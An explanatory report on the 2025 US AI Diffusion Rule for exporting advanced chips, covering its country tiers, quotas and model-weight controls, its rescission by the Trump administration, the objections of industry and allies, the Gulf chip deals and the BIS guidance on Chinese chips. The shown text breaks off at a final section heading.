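# Why the Trump administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and promoted exports of the American AI stack

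## What the Diffusion Rule did and the argument about time behind it

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States export regulation that would have required a government licence to send advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, issued it in January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May Donald Trump's administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which in its view would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, a lawyers' summary of the announcement.

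In July 2025 the White House ordered a programme to promote exports of the "American AI stack", a package of chips and infrastructure, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that BIS then removed it in a new rule that also restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips through data centres abroad.

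The argument for the Diffusion Rule depended on timing. If extremely powerful AI is only a few years away, and the country that leads when it arrives keeps its advantage, then a government can justify restrictions that would be hard to defend over several decades.

### Chips, licences and the measurement of computing power

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters called weights. Developers train the model by feeding it large quantities of data while an optimisation algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips working together for several months or more. Running a finished model for its users, called inference, needs the same kind of chip, and a popular service needs many of them.

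The usual yardstick is the H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. In a report, the US think tank IFP described the H100's successor, the H200, as essentially the same chip with more memory. It also noted that chips of this generation still power some of the largest AI data centres in the United States.

An export licence is permission from BIS to send a particular item to a particular recipient. BIS reviews some applications under a "presumption of approval" and others under a "presumption of denial", so the destination often determines the outcome in advance. A licence exception lets an exporter ship without applying if it meets set conditions. American jurisdiction also covers most advanced chips made abroad, because the factories that make them use American technology, software or equipment. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore need a BIS licence.

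BIS first restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the controls to other countries of concern. It also applied them to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5 (countries under US arms embargo), wherever those companies operate. Harithas (2025) described the Diffusion Rule as turning simple restrictions on China and a few other countries into a system governing who may import chips, how many, where they may go and how their owners must secure them.

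To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The technical notes to entry 3A090 on its control list define it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and the factor of 2 counts these as two operations. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers the chip handles. Counted this way, an H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. With 16-bit numbers, it performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so its TPP is the same.

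The Diffusion Rule applied to data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, and to those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and high enough performance per unit of chip area. An H100's TPP is more than three times the higher threshold.

### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained its reasoning in the preamble to the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Earlier controls had dealt with the danger that even small numbers of chips posed in a few countries, but BIS now saw a danger in selling large quantities to everyone else. It cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and concluded that only a worldwide licence requirement would let it see and stop such transactions.

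The requirement covered every destination, but it restricted three groups of countries to very different degrees. Lawyers soon called these groups tiers, as in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and twelve European countries. BIS chose places where the government had taken measures against diversion and where firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served common security interests. A company headquartered and located in this tier could generally buy chips without a licence once it had certified how it would use them. Among other things, it had to promise not to rent the chips to companies from outside the tier for training models above the rule's control threshold.

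Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the 22 countries of Group D:5, including China and Russia. BIS kept its existing restrictions on them, with a presumption of denial for license applications.

Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, fell into Tier 2. BIS set each of these countries a quota totalling 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. It would presume approval for licence applications up to that total and refuse them afterwards. A government that gave Washington suitable security assurances could have its country's quota raised by up to 100 per cent, though BIS had listed no such country when it published the rule.

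Small purchases did not count against a country's quota. A low-volume exception allowed any one recipient outside Tier 3 to receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year without a licence, and BIS counted only licensed chips against the quota. The exporter had to ship directly to the recipient, obtain a certificate that the recipient was within its limit, and send BIS a copy.

Large buyers could apply for one of two data-centre authorisations, which BIS would grant after an interagency review of security and ownership:

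- A *universal* authorisation was open to companies from Tier 1. It allowed them to build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3, within geographical limits. At most 25 per cent of a company's AI computing power could sit outside Tier 1, and at most 7 per cent in any single country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States.
- A *national* authorisation was open to companies from any country outside Tier 3 and covered data centres in one country. Each holder had its own allowance, which rose quarter by quarter and did not count against the country quota.

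Dividing the limits by the TPP of an H100 shows their scale.

| Provision | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, per recipient per year | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 |
| Country quota, 2025–2027 in total | 790,000,000 | about 50,000 |
| Country quota with full government assurances | 1,580,000,000 | about 100,000 |
| National authorisation, per company and country, first quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | about 40,000 |
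| National authorisation, last quarter of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | about 100,000 |
| National authorisation, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | about 320,000 |

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP, a threshold in the November 2026 rule, equals about 750 H100s. That is about 16,000 TPP per chip, which provides a rough check on the conversion. Because the limits applied to performance rather than the number of chips, a newer chip with twice the TPP would have used up twice as much of a quota.

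By 2027 a single company with a national authorisation could have held more than six times as much computing power as the standard quota allowed a whole country. BIS intended this difference to push buyers towards the authorisations, under which they would accept American security conditions.

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed, a reasonable rate for a large training run, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, the 1,700 chips allowed under the low-volume exception would need nearly five years to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for the rule's control on models, so the exception was of little use to anyone trying to match the leading laboratories. A country's whole quota of 50,000, gathered in one cluster, could train such a model in about two months, but BIS expected the leading laboratories to be building much larger clusters by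 2027.

### The control on model weights

The rule also created the first American export control on AI models themselves. It covered the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. BIS gave two reasons for focusing on weights. A thief who copies them gets the result of the whole training run without needing the chips, and anyone who has them can more easily remove safeguards, such as those against helping someone make a biological weapon.

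Outside Tier 1, BIS would apply a presumption of denial to license applications for recipients with foreign headquarters. Tier 1 companies could store controlled model weights in any country outside Tier 3 if they met security requirements. The control also covered foreign models trained on chips under American jurisdiction.

The rule exempted open models, whose weights anyone can download. BIS judged that they were then less capable than the best closed models and that, for the moment, the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks. The rule also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since nobody would have a reason to steal it. The capability threshold for controlling closed models would therefore have risen as open models improved.

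Customers abroad could still have used the most advanced American models over the internet, because BIS placed no new restrictions on access through apps and APIs. The agency wanted to control where model weights and the largest computing clusters were located, and it regarded remote use of models as a safe way to spread the benefits of AI.

### The critical-window argument in four premises

The critical-window argument holds that a limited period before transformative AI will settle lasting advantage, so that restricting rivals' computing power during that period is worth high costs. It has four premises:

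1. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes economic and military power on a very large scale, may come within years.
2. A lead at that time has lasting effects.
3. Computing power decides who leads.
4. Rivals cannot replace the denied chips before then.

Denying a rival chips gives it a reason to build its own, so the value of the restriction depends largely on whether transformative AI or the rival's substitutes arrive first. If transformative AI arrives first, the restricting country loses sales and influence for a few years but, on premise 2, keeps the benefit for much longer. If the substitutes arrive first, it has given up sales and influence only to delay its rival. The policy can therefore look sensible to someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 and foolish to someone who expects it in 2050, even if they agree about everything else.

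Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, made nearly the same argument when it urged the Trump administration to keep the Diffusion Rule in the spring of 2025. "The strategic window for export controls is now—not later," it wrote. It estimated that powerful AI might emerge by 2027 and predicted that the first nation to develop it would gain a decisive strategic advantage. On substitutes, it pointed to Chinese chipmakers' production and engineering problems, and it argued that controls would be most effective only if the government applied them immediately. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. Its statement is evidence of how supporters defended the rule, but it does not establish what the officials who wrote the rule believed.

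BIS was more cautious, and its preamble supports the four premises to very different degrees. It is most explicit about computing power. BIS treated the number of operations used in training as a reasonable proxy for a model's capability, and it stated that nobody could train a model beyond 10²⁶ operations without advanced chips. A companion rule on chip manufacturing, published in the Federal Register the next day as *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), likewise described such chips as necessary for the AI capabilities that could improve weapons and military decisions. But BIS also credited better algorithms for part of closed models' lead over open ones, and it expected that better measures of capability than training operations might appear.

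BIS based its argument about substitutes on current conditions. It had found that many foreign developers of advanced models were using chips made with American technology, and it reasoned that countries of concern could not train comparable models without thousands of such chips. BIS did not forecast in the preamble when Chinese manufacturers might supply substitutes. It had other rules meant to delay that, including controls on chipmaking equipment and on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

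The preamble gives no date for transformative AI either. The closest it comes is a judgment by government experts that the next generation of models, those trained on about 10²⁶ operations, would make it significantly easier to carry out activities that threaten national security. This judgment concerns near-term dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and does not depend on a sudden transformation of world power. The preamble offers even less support for the idea of a lasting advantage. BIS called American leadership in AI a core national security interest, as the export control statute does for technology in general, but it did not argue that a lead at one particular moment would guarantee a lasting advantage. The permanent harm it described was that a terrorist group could obtain a model's weights and keep them.

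The concern with time shows in how BIS set the allowances for national authorisations. It estimated how large a cluster the most advanced models would need in each period, then fixed the limit "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind". The allowances grew eightfold between the start of 2025 and 2027 because BIS expected the leading clusters to grow at a similar pace. It set no limits beyond 2027 and planned to review the allowances every year. Such a rule lets foreign buyers advance but keeps them behind the frontier, and someone who accepted the critical-window argument would value that lag highly. BIS also had a more modest reason for the delay, which holds whether or not a decisive moment is coming. The delay would give governments and developers time to understand the risks of each generation of models, and to prepare safeguards, before the weights and the largest clusters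 spread around the world.

### Chronology

The Diffusion Rule was in legal force for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it. After the May 2025 announcement, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The older controls on China remained. BIS formally ended the Diffusion Rule with a new rule that it released on 16 November 2026 and scheduled for publication three days later, as lawyers reported in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

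| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule takes effect, with compliance due from 15 May; publication follows on 15 January |
| 23 January 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which orders a review of Biden-era AI policies and a new action plan |
| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department announces that it will rescind the rule and will not enforce it |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, and President Trump signs Executive Order 14320 on exports of the American AI stack |
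| March 2026 | Draft of a replacement rule, which the Commerce Department withdrew |
| 19 November 2026 | A new interim final rule takes effect, removes the Diffusion Rule and adds controls on remote access to chips |

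## The case against country tiers: burdens on US firms and harm to alliances

The Commerce Department gave two reasons for dropping the Diffusion Rule in a short press release, with one sentence about American companies and one about foreign governments. Chipmakers, cloud companies and the European Commission had made the same objections months earlier, in enough detail to test.

### The announcement of May 2025

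The Commerce Department published the Bureau of Industry and Security's release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), on 13 May, two days before companies would have had to comply with the rule. The department claimed that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", imposed burdensome requirements on companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status".

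In his own statement, Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS, promised to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries. He called the Biden administration's policies ill-conceived and counterproductive. His approach still distinguished between countries. Kessler would have to decide which governments deserved trust, but he gave no list or criteria.

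BIS revised the release within days. It first wrote that the department had "initiated" a rescission, judging by the summary in Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), a law firm's note that also records an updated version by 16 May. In the update, the department "announced" one. Under either wording the repeal was incomplete, because an agency removes a regulation by publishing another, and BIS said only that it planned to do so. Until then, companies depended on Kessler's instruction to his enforcement staff, which he could have withdrawn.

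BIS also promised a replacement rule "in the future" but gave no date or description of its contents. A source had told Axios (2025) on 8 May that the administration planned new guidance within a few months.

The release contains no estimate of compliance costs, lost sales or the number of licences that companies would have needed. In it, the department did not argue that restricted buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers, although companies had been making that argument since January. It also made no forecast of AI progress. A government might have dropped the rule because it expected transformative AI later than its predecessor did, or because it expected such AI soon and thought quotas were a poor way to stay ahead. The department gave neither explanation, so the release shows that officials disliked the rule but not which premise of the critical-window argument, if any, they rejected.

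### From licences to lost innovation

The department did not explain how the rule would have stifled innovation. The most natural reading is a chain of four steps, each of which needs its own evidence: companies would need licences for sales that previously required none, applying would take time and money, some customers would give up or buy less, and American companies would earn less and so spend less on research.

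Nvidia made the broadest version of the complaint in January 2025. Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass" of more than 200 pages that officials had drafted in secret. He argued that American companies had stayed ahead by competing in open markets, and that the rule would give officials control over how those companies designed and marketed chips, computers and software around the world. He gave no figures for lost sales or for research. Nvidia had more to lose than anyone, since it held over 80 per cent of the market for graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips used for most AI work), according to Fortune (2025).

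Ken Glueck (2025), executive vice president of the American software and cloud company Oracle, claimed in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 per cent. He was writing on 5 January about a draft, and he cited a newspaper article without showing a calculation. The figure is hard to accept as a share of sales, because American companies could sell freely at home, with few obstacles in 18 of the richest markets abroad, and in large numbers elsewhere. It looks more like a share of countries. Glueck later counted about 143 countries in the middle tier, or 77 per cent of the total, but countries do not all buy the same number of chips.

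Glueck's account of the compliance burden is stronger. In a second article, *America Last* (2025), he described what a cloud company would have needed to do to obtain a universal authorisation, the permission to build data centres in most of the world. It would have had to add up the computing power of all its chips, including those used for games or office software, and keep the total within the rule's geographical limits. Its data centres would also have had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's security standard for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data. That standard involves yearly outside audits and special rules on staff and access.

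According to Glueck, no data centre abroad met the standard, because one of its controls requires a location under US jurisdiction. Taken literally, that control would have made the authorisation useless for its main purpose, building data centres abroad. BIS would presumably have had to waive or reinterpret the control, which Glueck had earlier described as a rule about where to store US government data. But a company planning a data centre in early 2025 could not know what BIS would decide, and such uncertainty can delay an investment even if the agency eventually rules in the company's favour.

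Glueck was less convincing about the geographical limits. He divided the 25 per cent limit for the whole middle tier by the 7 per cent limit for any one country in it, and concluded that the rule shrank 143 countries to about three and a half. The division is right, but the conclusion holds only for a company that puts the maximum in every country it enters. A provider that owned the equivalent of one million H100s could place 250,000 in the middle tier, with 70,000 in Poland, 70,000 in India and 110,000 spread over dozens of other countries. The 70,000 in Poland would be more than Poland's entire national quota of about 50,000, and three such providers could together bring in 210,000.

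The example also shows that the burden would have fallen unevenly. A limit set as a share of a company's total gives the largest companies the most room in each country, while a local company without an authorisation has to compete for the national quota. SemiAnalysis made this point bluntly in the headline of *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), which included the phrases "Microsoft Regulatory Capture" and "Oracle Tears". It also listed stranded capacity in Malaysia and the end of "sovereign AI", meaning AI infrastructure that a country owns and controls itself.

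In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published in February 2025, Microsoft asked the administration to abolish the rule's quantitative caps but keep its security standards for data centres and its restrictions on who could use them. It also asked for more resources for the Commerce Department, so that officials could approve applications faster and catch more smuggling. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States. Spending is only a rough guide to computing power, but on these figures the company was already close to meeting the requirement to keep half its computing power at home. Its main complaint was that customers in the middle tier had begun to worry that they would not be able to buy enough American capacity later on.

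The rule's exemptions weaken the second and third steps of the chain for most buyers. The low-volume exception let each company or institution buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, or some $50 million of hardware at roughly $30,000 a chip. The Law Society of Ireland's *Tougher US AI chip-export rules concern EU* reported that the exemption covered orders typical of universities, medical institutions and research organisations. The Biden White House claimed that the overwhelming majority of chip orders fell under this limit. That may well be true, but a few very large purchases account for much of the demand for AI chips, and those purchases needed permission.

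Glueck had dismissed the draft's low-volume exception as almost meaningless. In that draft, all exporters to a country shared a single cap. BIS gave each recipient a separate allowance in the published rule, and gave companies 120 days to comply with most of it instead of the 60 he had complained about. The final text was therefore easier on ordinary buyers than his first article suggests, though he thought it worse in other respects.

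Lower purchases by large buyers would not necessarily have reduced American companies' sales. As long as demand for advanced chips exceeds supply, a chip that cannot go to Malaysia goes to Texas or Japan, and the seller's income hardly changes. Glueck himself wrote that demand for AI chips was "only increasing". The loss would have come later, if supply caught up with demand or if customers had by then settled on another supplier's technology. Nvidia did report a $5.5 billion charge that spring, but *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips* (Lim, 2025) traces it to tighter controls on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. The Trump administration had imposed those controls in April, so it was evidently willing to accept a heavy cost to an American company when it thought the security reason good enough.

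Nobody in this dispute offered evidence for the argument's last step, that lower sales would lead to less research. The innovation objection is therefore well supported as a complaint about paperwork, uncertainty and the treatment of large projects abroad, but unsupported as a prediction about American research.

Oracle's articles also suggest that someone could oppose the rule without doubting that powerful AI was near. Glueck agreed that the government must control the development abroad of frontier models (the most advanced ones) with the potential to create artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He proposed that officials identify the few data centres large enough to train such models, find out who controlled them, and regulate only those. He also wanted BIS to withdraw the rule and consult industry first, arguing that there was no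 AI crisis that "can't wait 90 days". A believer in the critical-window argument could accept both proposals. That argument is for controlling the largest clusters, and three months is a short delay even for someone who expects transformative AI in two years.

### Allies in the middle tier

The objection about alliances had a firmer basis in the rule's text, because its list of first-tier countries showed which governments BIS had left out. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) names 17 EU members outside the first tier. They were Portugal, Luxembourg, Austria, Greece, Malta and Cyprus, together with all eleven members that once had communist governments, from Estonia and Poland to Romania and Bulgaria. Fourteen of the 17 belong to NATO, so the United States is bound by treaty to defend them. The middle tier also included Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and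 Mexico.

BIS did not publish an assessment of each country against its criteria for the first tier, and the results were hard to explain. Glueck observed that Israel was in the same category as Yemen. He also noted that the draft's list of 20 favoured countries included Poland and Switzerland, but the final list of 18 left them out without public explanation.

The country tiers caused a particular problem for the EU, because goods are supposed to move freely within its single market. US controls apply to re-exports as well as direct sales, so a company moving chips from Germany to Poland would have had to consider US licensing rules. Members of the European Parliament complained that the rule split member states into tiers and endangered the single market. The Polish Institute of International Affairs warned in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* that the restrictions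 could obstruct Poland's plan to digitalise its economy by 2035. It also expected that companies from first-tier countries would find it harder to build data centres in second-tier countries, and that unequal access to chips would strain relations within the EU.

The European Commission protested as soon as Washington released the rule. The *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, who were responsible for technology and trade respectively, argued that the whole EU should be able to buy advanced chips without limits. They wrote that the EU cooperated closely with the United States on security and was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They had already raised the matter with the outgoing administration and looked forward to discussing it with the next one.

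Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, criticized the middle tier at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 8 May 2025. When Senator Andy Kim asked how the government could help spread American technology, Smith cited the tier as an example of what to avoid. He said the rule had told 120 nations "that they couldn't necessarily count on us" for the AI they wanted and needed (ABC News, *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*). According to a summary of the hearing by Tiber Creek Group (2025), a Washington lobbying firm, Smith recommended reforming the rule but keeping controls to prevent chips from reaching China or the wrong users.

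Microsoft had described the effect in Poland three months earlier. Smith had just been in Warsaw to announce a $700 million expansion of the company's data centres with Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister. Microsoft pointed out that the Trump administration was pressing Europe to buy more American goods while the rule left Polish leaders wondering whether they would be allowed to buy American chips. This account is limited as evidence. Microsoft reported worry, which can affect long-term decisions, but it named no customer that had cancelled an order, and it announced its own expansion while the rule was on the books.

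The Commission welcomed the administration's decision to drop the rule. ABC News attributes to Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier the view that the rule would have undermined US relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". That wording matches the Commerce Department's release exactly, so either Regnier was repeating the department's language or a reporter attached it to the wrong speaker. Either way, it is poor evidence that European officials reached this view independently. The Commission's January statement, written before Trump took office, is a better guide to what they thought.

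These complaints support the view that BIS had offended friendly governments, but they do not by themselves justify abolishing the whole rule. BIS could have moved Poland, Portugal and the other EU members into the first tier and kept the licensing system for everyone else. Glueck called the first tier "entirely too small", and Microsoft asked the administration to stop relegating allies to a lower tier and to remove the caps. The Commerce Department did not explain in May why it preferred repeal to a longer list of allies.

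### Tiers as leverage for security agreements

Defenders of the rule thought unequal access had a purpose. The United States made nearly all the chips other countries wanted, so it could ask for something in exchange. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) described the rule as an attempt to set the export and security terms for the AI market in the years ahead. Gina Raimondo, Commerce Secretary when BIS issued the rule, said it would "help build a trusted technology ecosystem around the world", in remarks quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*. Anthropic similarly argued in its submission to the Trump administration that the framework would let the United States set standards for future AI and keep powerful infrastructure from China.

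Governments and companies in the middle tier had to accept American security conditions if they wanted more chips than the quotas allowed. These conditions would protect against smuggling and theft in ways the United States could not have required of a foreign country by law. Because BIS published the terms in advance, every government would know roughly what it could gain and have some assurance that its neighbours faced the same conditions.

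This defence is hard to reconcile with the claim that the quotas were generous, because a government has no reason to bargain over a quota it doesn't need to exceed. Both can be true only if most countries needed far less than their quotas and a few needed far more, which was probably the situation in 2025. A quota of 50,000 H100s over three years was a lot of computing power for a small country, but it constrained Malaysia, India and the Gulf states, where companies were planning very large data centres. The leverage would have been strongest in those countries.

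Lawyers at Sheppard Mullin, writing on Mondaq, also pointed out that BIS had given friendly countries no clear path into the first tier. A government could double its quota, but BIS had not explained how it could escape quotas altogether. A larger quota would not have fully satisfied a government like Poland's, which resented its lower status at least as much as the limit on chips.

The value of the leverage also depended on whether a buyer could get comparable chips from another supplier, and the two sides disagreed completely about this.

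### Bilateral agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE

Trump was visiting the Gulf in the week of the announcement, and the agreements he made there are the clearest example of the country-by-country deals his administration preferred to published tiers. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had both been in the middle tier. After the administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, exporters still needed licenses to send advanced chips to either country, because older controls already covered Country Group D:4, to which both belong. Washington could now use those licenses to bargain with each country separately.

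The Decoder reported that Humain, a new state-owned company in Saudi Arabia, had announced plans for AI infrastructure there with hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. Nvidia said the first phase would have 18,000. In the UAE, the US and Emirati governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, the output of about five large nuclear reactors. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati technology company, and the rest to American companies building data centres in the UAE.

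In return, according to the White House, the UAE agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, to protect American technology against diversion, and to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS asked foreign buyers to take security measures and American companies to keep a share of their computing power at home, but it did not ask foreign governments for investment.

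The reported quantities were much larger than the rule would have allowed. Nvidia's newest chips in 2025 had at least twice the TPP of an H100, so 100,000 of them a year would have given G42 alone the equivalent of at least 600,000 H100s in three years. A national authorisation, the rule's most generous route for a company like G42, would have allowed it about 320,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2027, and only if BIS accepted its security arrangements.

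The first licences were much more modest. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s each, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. A chip of that generation has two to four times the TPP of an H100, depending on the number format, so each company could buy the equivalent of 70,000 to 140,000 H100s. A national authorisation under the Diffusion Rule would have allowed each of them about 100,000 at the end of 2025. After six months of negotiating without tiers or quotas, the administration had therefore approved about as much computing power for each company as BIS had planned to allow under the old system.

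Half a year passed between the announcements in the Gulf and these licences. Companies had objected to the Diffusion Rule partly because they feared waiting for permission, but Humain and G42 still had to wait under bilateral agreements.

Bargaining country by country lets American officials fit the conditions to each country, ask for investment as well as security, and avoid publicly telling an ally that it belongs in the second tier. But because the terms vary, other governments cannot see what they would have to offer, and one that receives worse terms than the UAE may feel as slighted as Poland did in January. Negotiation also takes up senior officials' time. Two agreements in a week are possible during a presidential visit, but no administration could do that for 143 countries. For most of them, the new licence requirement disappeared in May 2025 and no agreement replaced it.

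### New guidance on China

On the day it announced the rescission, BIS also published three guidance documents that tightened its policy towards China. The research company Kharon saw them as taking a "narrower aim" at Chinese access in place of a worldwide system. The documents were not regulations, but they set new standards for what a company ought to know about its customers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. Many export offences depend on knowledge, so a company that ignores a published warning sign will find it hard to claim later that it suspected nothing.

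The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 warning signs of smuggling and seven checks that sellers should carry out. The warning signs include a customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls on China began, and one that gives only a residential address for a large order. They also include a data centre that cannot show it has enough power and cooling for the chips, and a cloud company that cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. BIS advised sellers to find out who ultimately owns a customer and to get written confirmation from the data centre, preferably backed by a visit or an independent audit.

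BIS recommended extra scrutiny for data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 10 megawatts can power about 7,000 of them. The recommendation resembles Glueck's proposal to focus on the largest sites, but its threshold is far below the hundreds of thousands of chips he had in mind.

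The administration's first objection to the Diffusion Rule was that its requirements were burdensome, yet in its own guidance it asked companies to investigate ownership, inspect data centres and collect certificates from their customers. These obligations were lighter than the rule's, since BIS set no quotas and required no licence for most countries, but they were vaguer. The Sheppard Mullin lawyers observed that the guidance also put more of the work on chip sellers. Much of it had fallen on data centre operators that wanted an authorisation under the Diffusion Rule.

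The second document concerned the use of American chips to train AI models for Chinese companies. A Chinese developer need not import chips if it can rent them over a network from a data centre in another country, an arrangement known as infrastructure as a service. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), officials warned that three activities might need a licence:

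- Selling advanced chips to a data-centre company that will use them to train models for a party headquartered in China, Macau or another Country Group D:5 country.
- Changing the use of chips that a data-centre company already owns so that they serve such a party.
- Providing support or services, as an American person or company, for such training.

The requirement applied only if the seller or provider knew that the model would serve a military-intelligence purpose or help to develop weapons of mass destruction. This condition is hard to meet, because a Chinese company that rents chips to train a general-purpose chatbot is unlikely to disclose a military use, and the provider may have no way to discover one. BIS tried to strengthen the warning by saying it could add foreign companies to the Entity List, its register of parties that need a licence to receive American goods, even if they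 had broken no rule.

According to the Sheppard Mullin lawyers, the Diffusion Rule had gone further. BIS had paired its control on model weights with a presumption that certain cloud services would lead to an unlicensed export of a controlled model, which in effect restricted what providers could do for Chinese customers. The lawyers concluded that rescinding the rule reopened a gap BIS had worried about since 2023, and they expected the replacement rule to address it. The department's press release also mentioned chips used for "training and inference of Chinese AI models", but the policy statement covered only training. A Chinese company could therefore rent American chips to run a finished model for its customers without falling under any of the statement's three warnings.

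The third document dealt with Chinese chips and caused by far the most trouble abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) named three Huawei processors, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, use, store, finance or service an item under American jurisdiction if they know it is connected with an export violation. BIS reasoned that Huawei's chips were probably designed with American software or made with equipment based on American technology, so sending the designs to the factory, or the finished chips back to Huawei, would probably have required a licence. Without a licence, the chips were the product of a violation, and anyone using them risked penalties including imprisonment. BIS made an exception for people who acquired a chip only to test it or take it apart.

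BIS applied this reasoning to all advanced chips designed by Chinese companies and to users everywhere. The law firm Crowell & Moring concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* that this amounted to a prohibition for Americans and foreigners alike.

The department had been even more direct in the first version of its press release, which said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, according to The Star's *China accuses US of undermining trade talks with warnings against Huawei chips* (2025). The two governments had just agreed in Geneva to suspend a trade war, with American tariffs falling from 145 to 30 per cent, and Beijing accused Washington of undermining the agreement. The department then changed the text so that it only alerted industry to the "risks" of using Chinese chips. China's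 commerce ministry replied that the guidance was still discriminatory despite the new wording, the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported. Two days later, the ministry threatened legal consequences for anyone who helped carry out the American measures.

The ministry had a point about the substance, since the guidance still included the threat of penalties. A data-centre company in Malaysia or Brazil could now buy American chips without a quota, but Washington might punish it for buying Huawei's chips, and Beijing might punish it for refusing them on Washington's instructions. American officials were treating Huawei as a serious competitor outside China by discouraging purchases of Chinese chips, although Huawei told Lim that month that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

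## The claim that restricted buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers

American officials tried to discourage purchases of Huawei chips because they feared backfill, in which a rival's products replace the ones a government restricts. By this reasoning, if Malaysia could not buy enough Nvidia chips, it would buy Huawei's, and the United States would lose the sale without limiting anyone's computing power. ABC News reported that Nvidia, its American competitor AMD and several affected countries had warned of this. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster thought BIS seemed to have accepted the argument, although BIS's press release did not mention it.

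### Sacks's case for selling abroad

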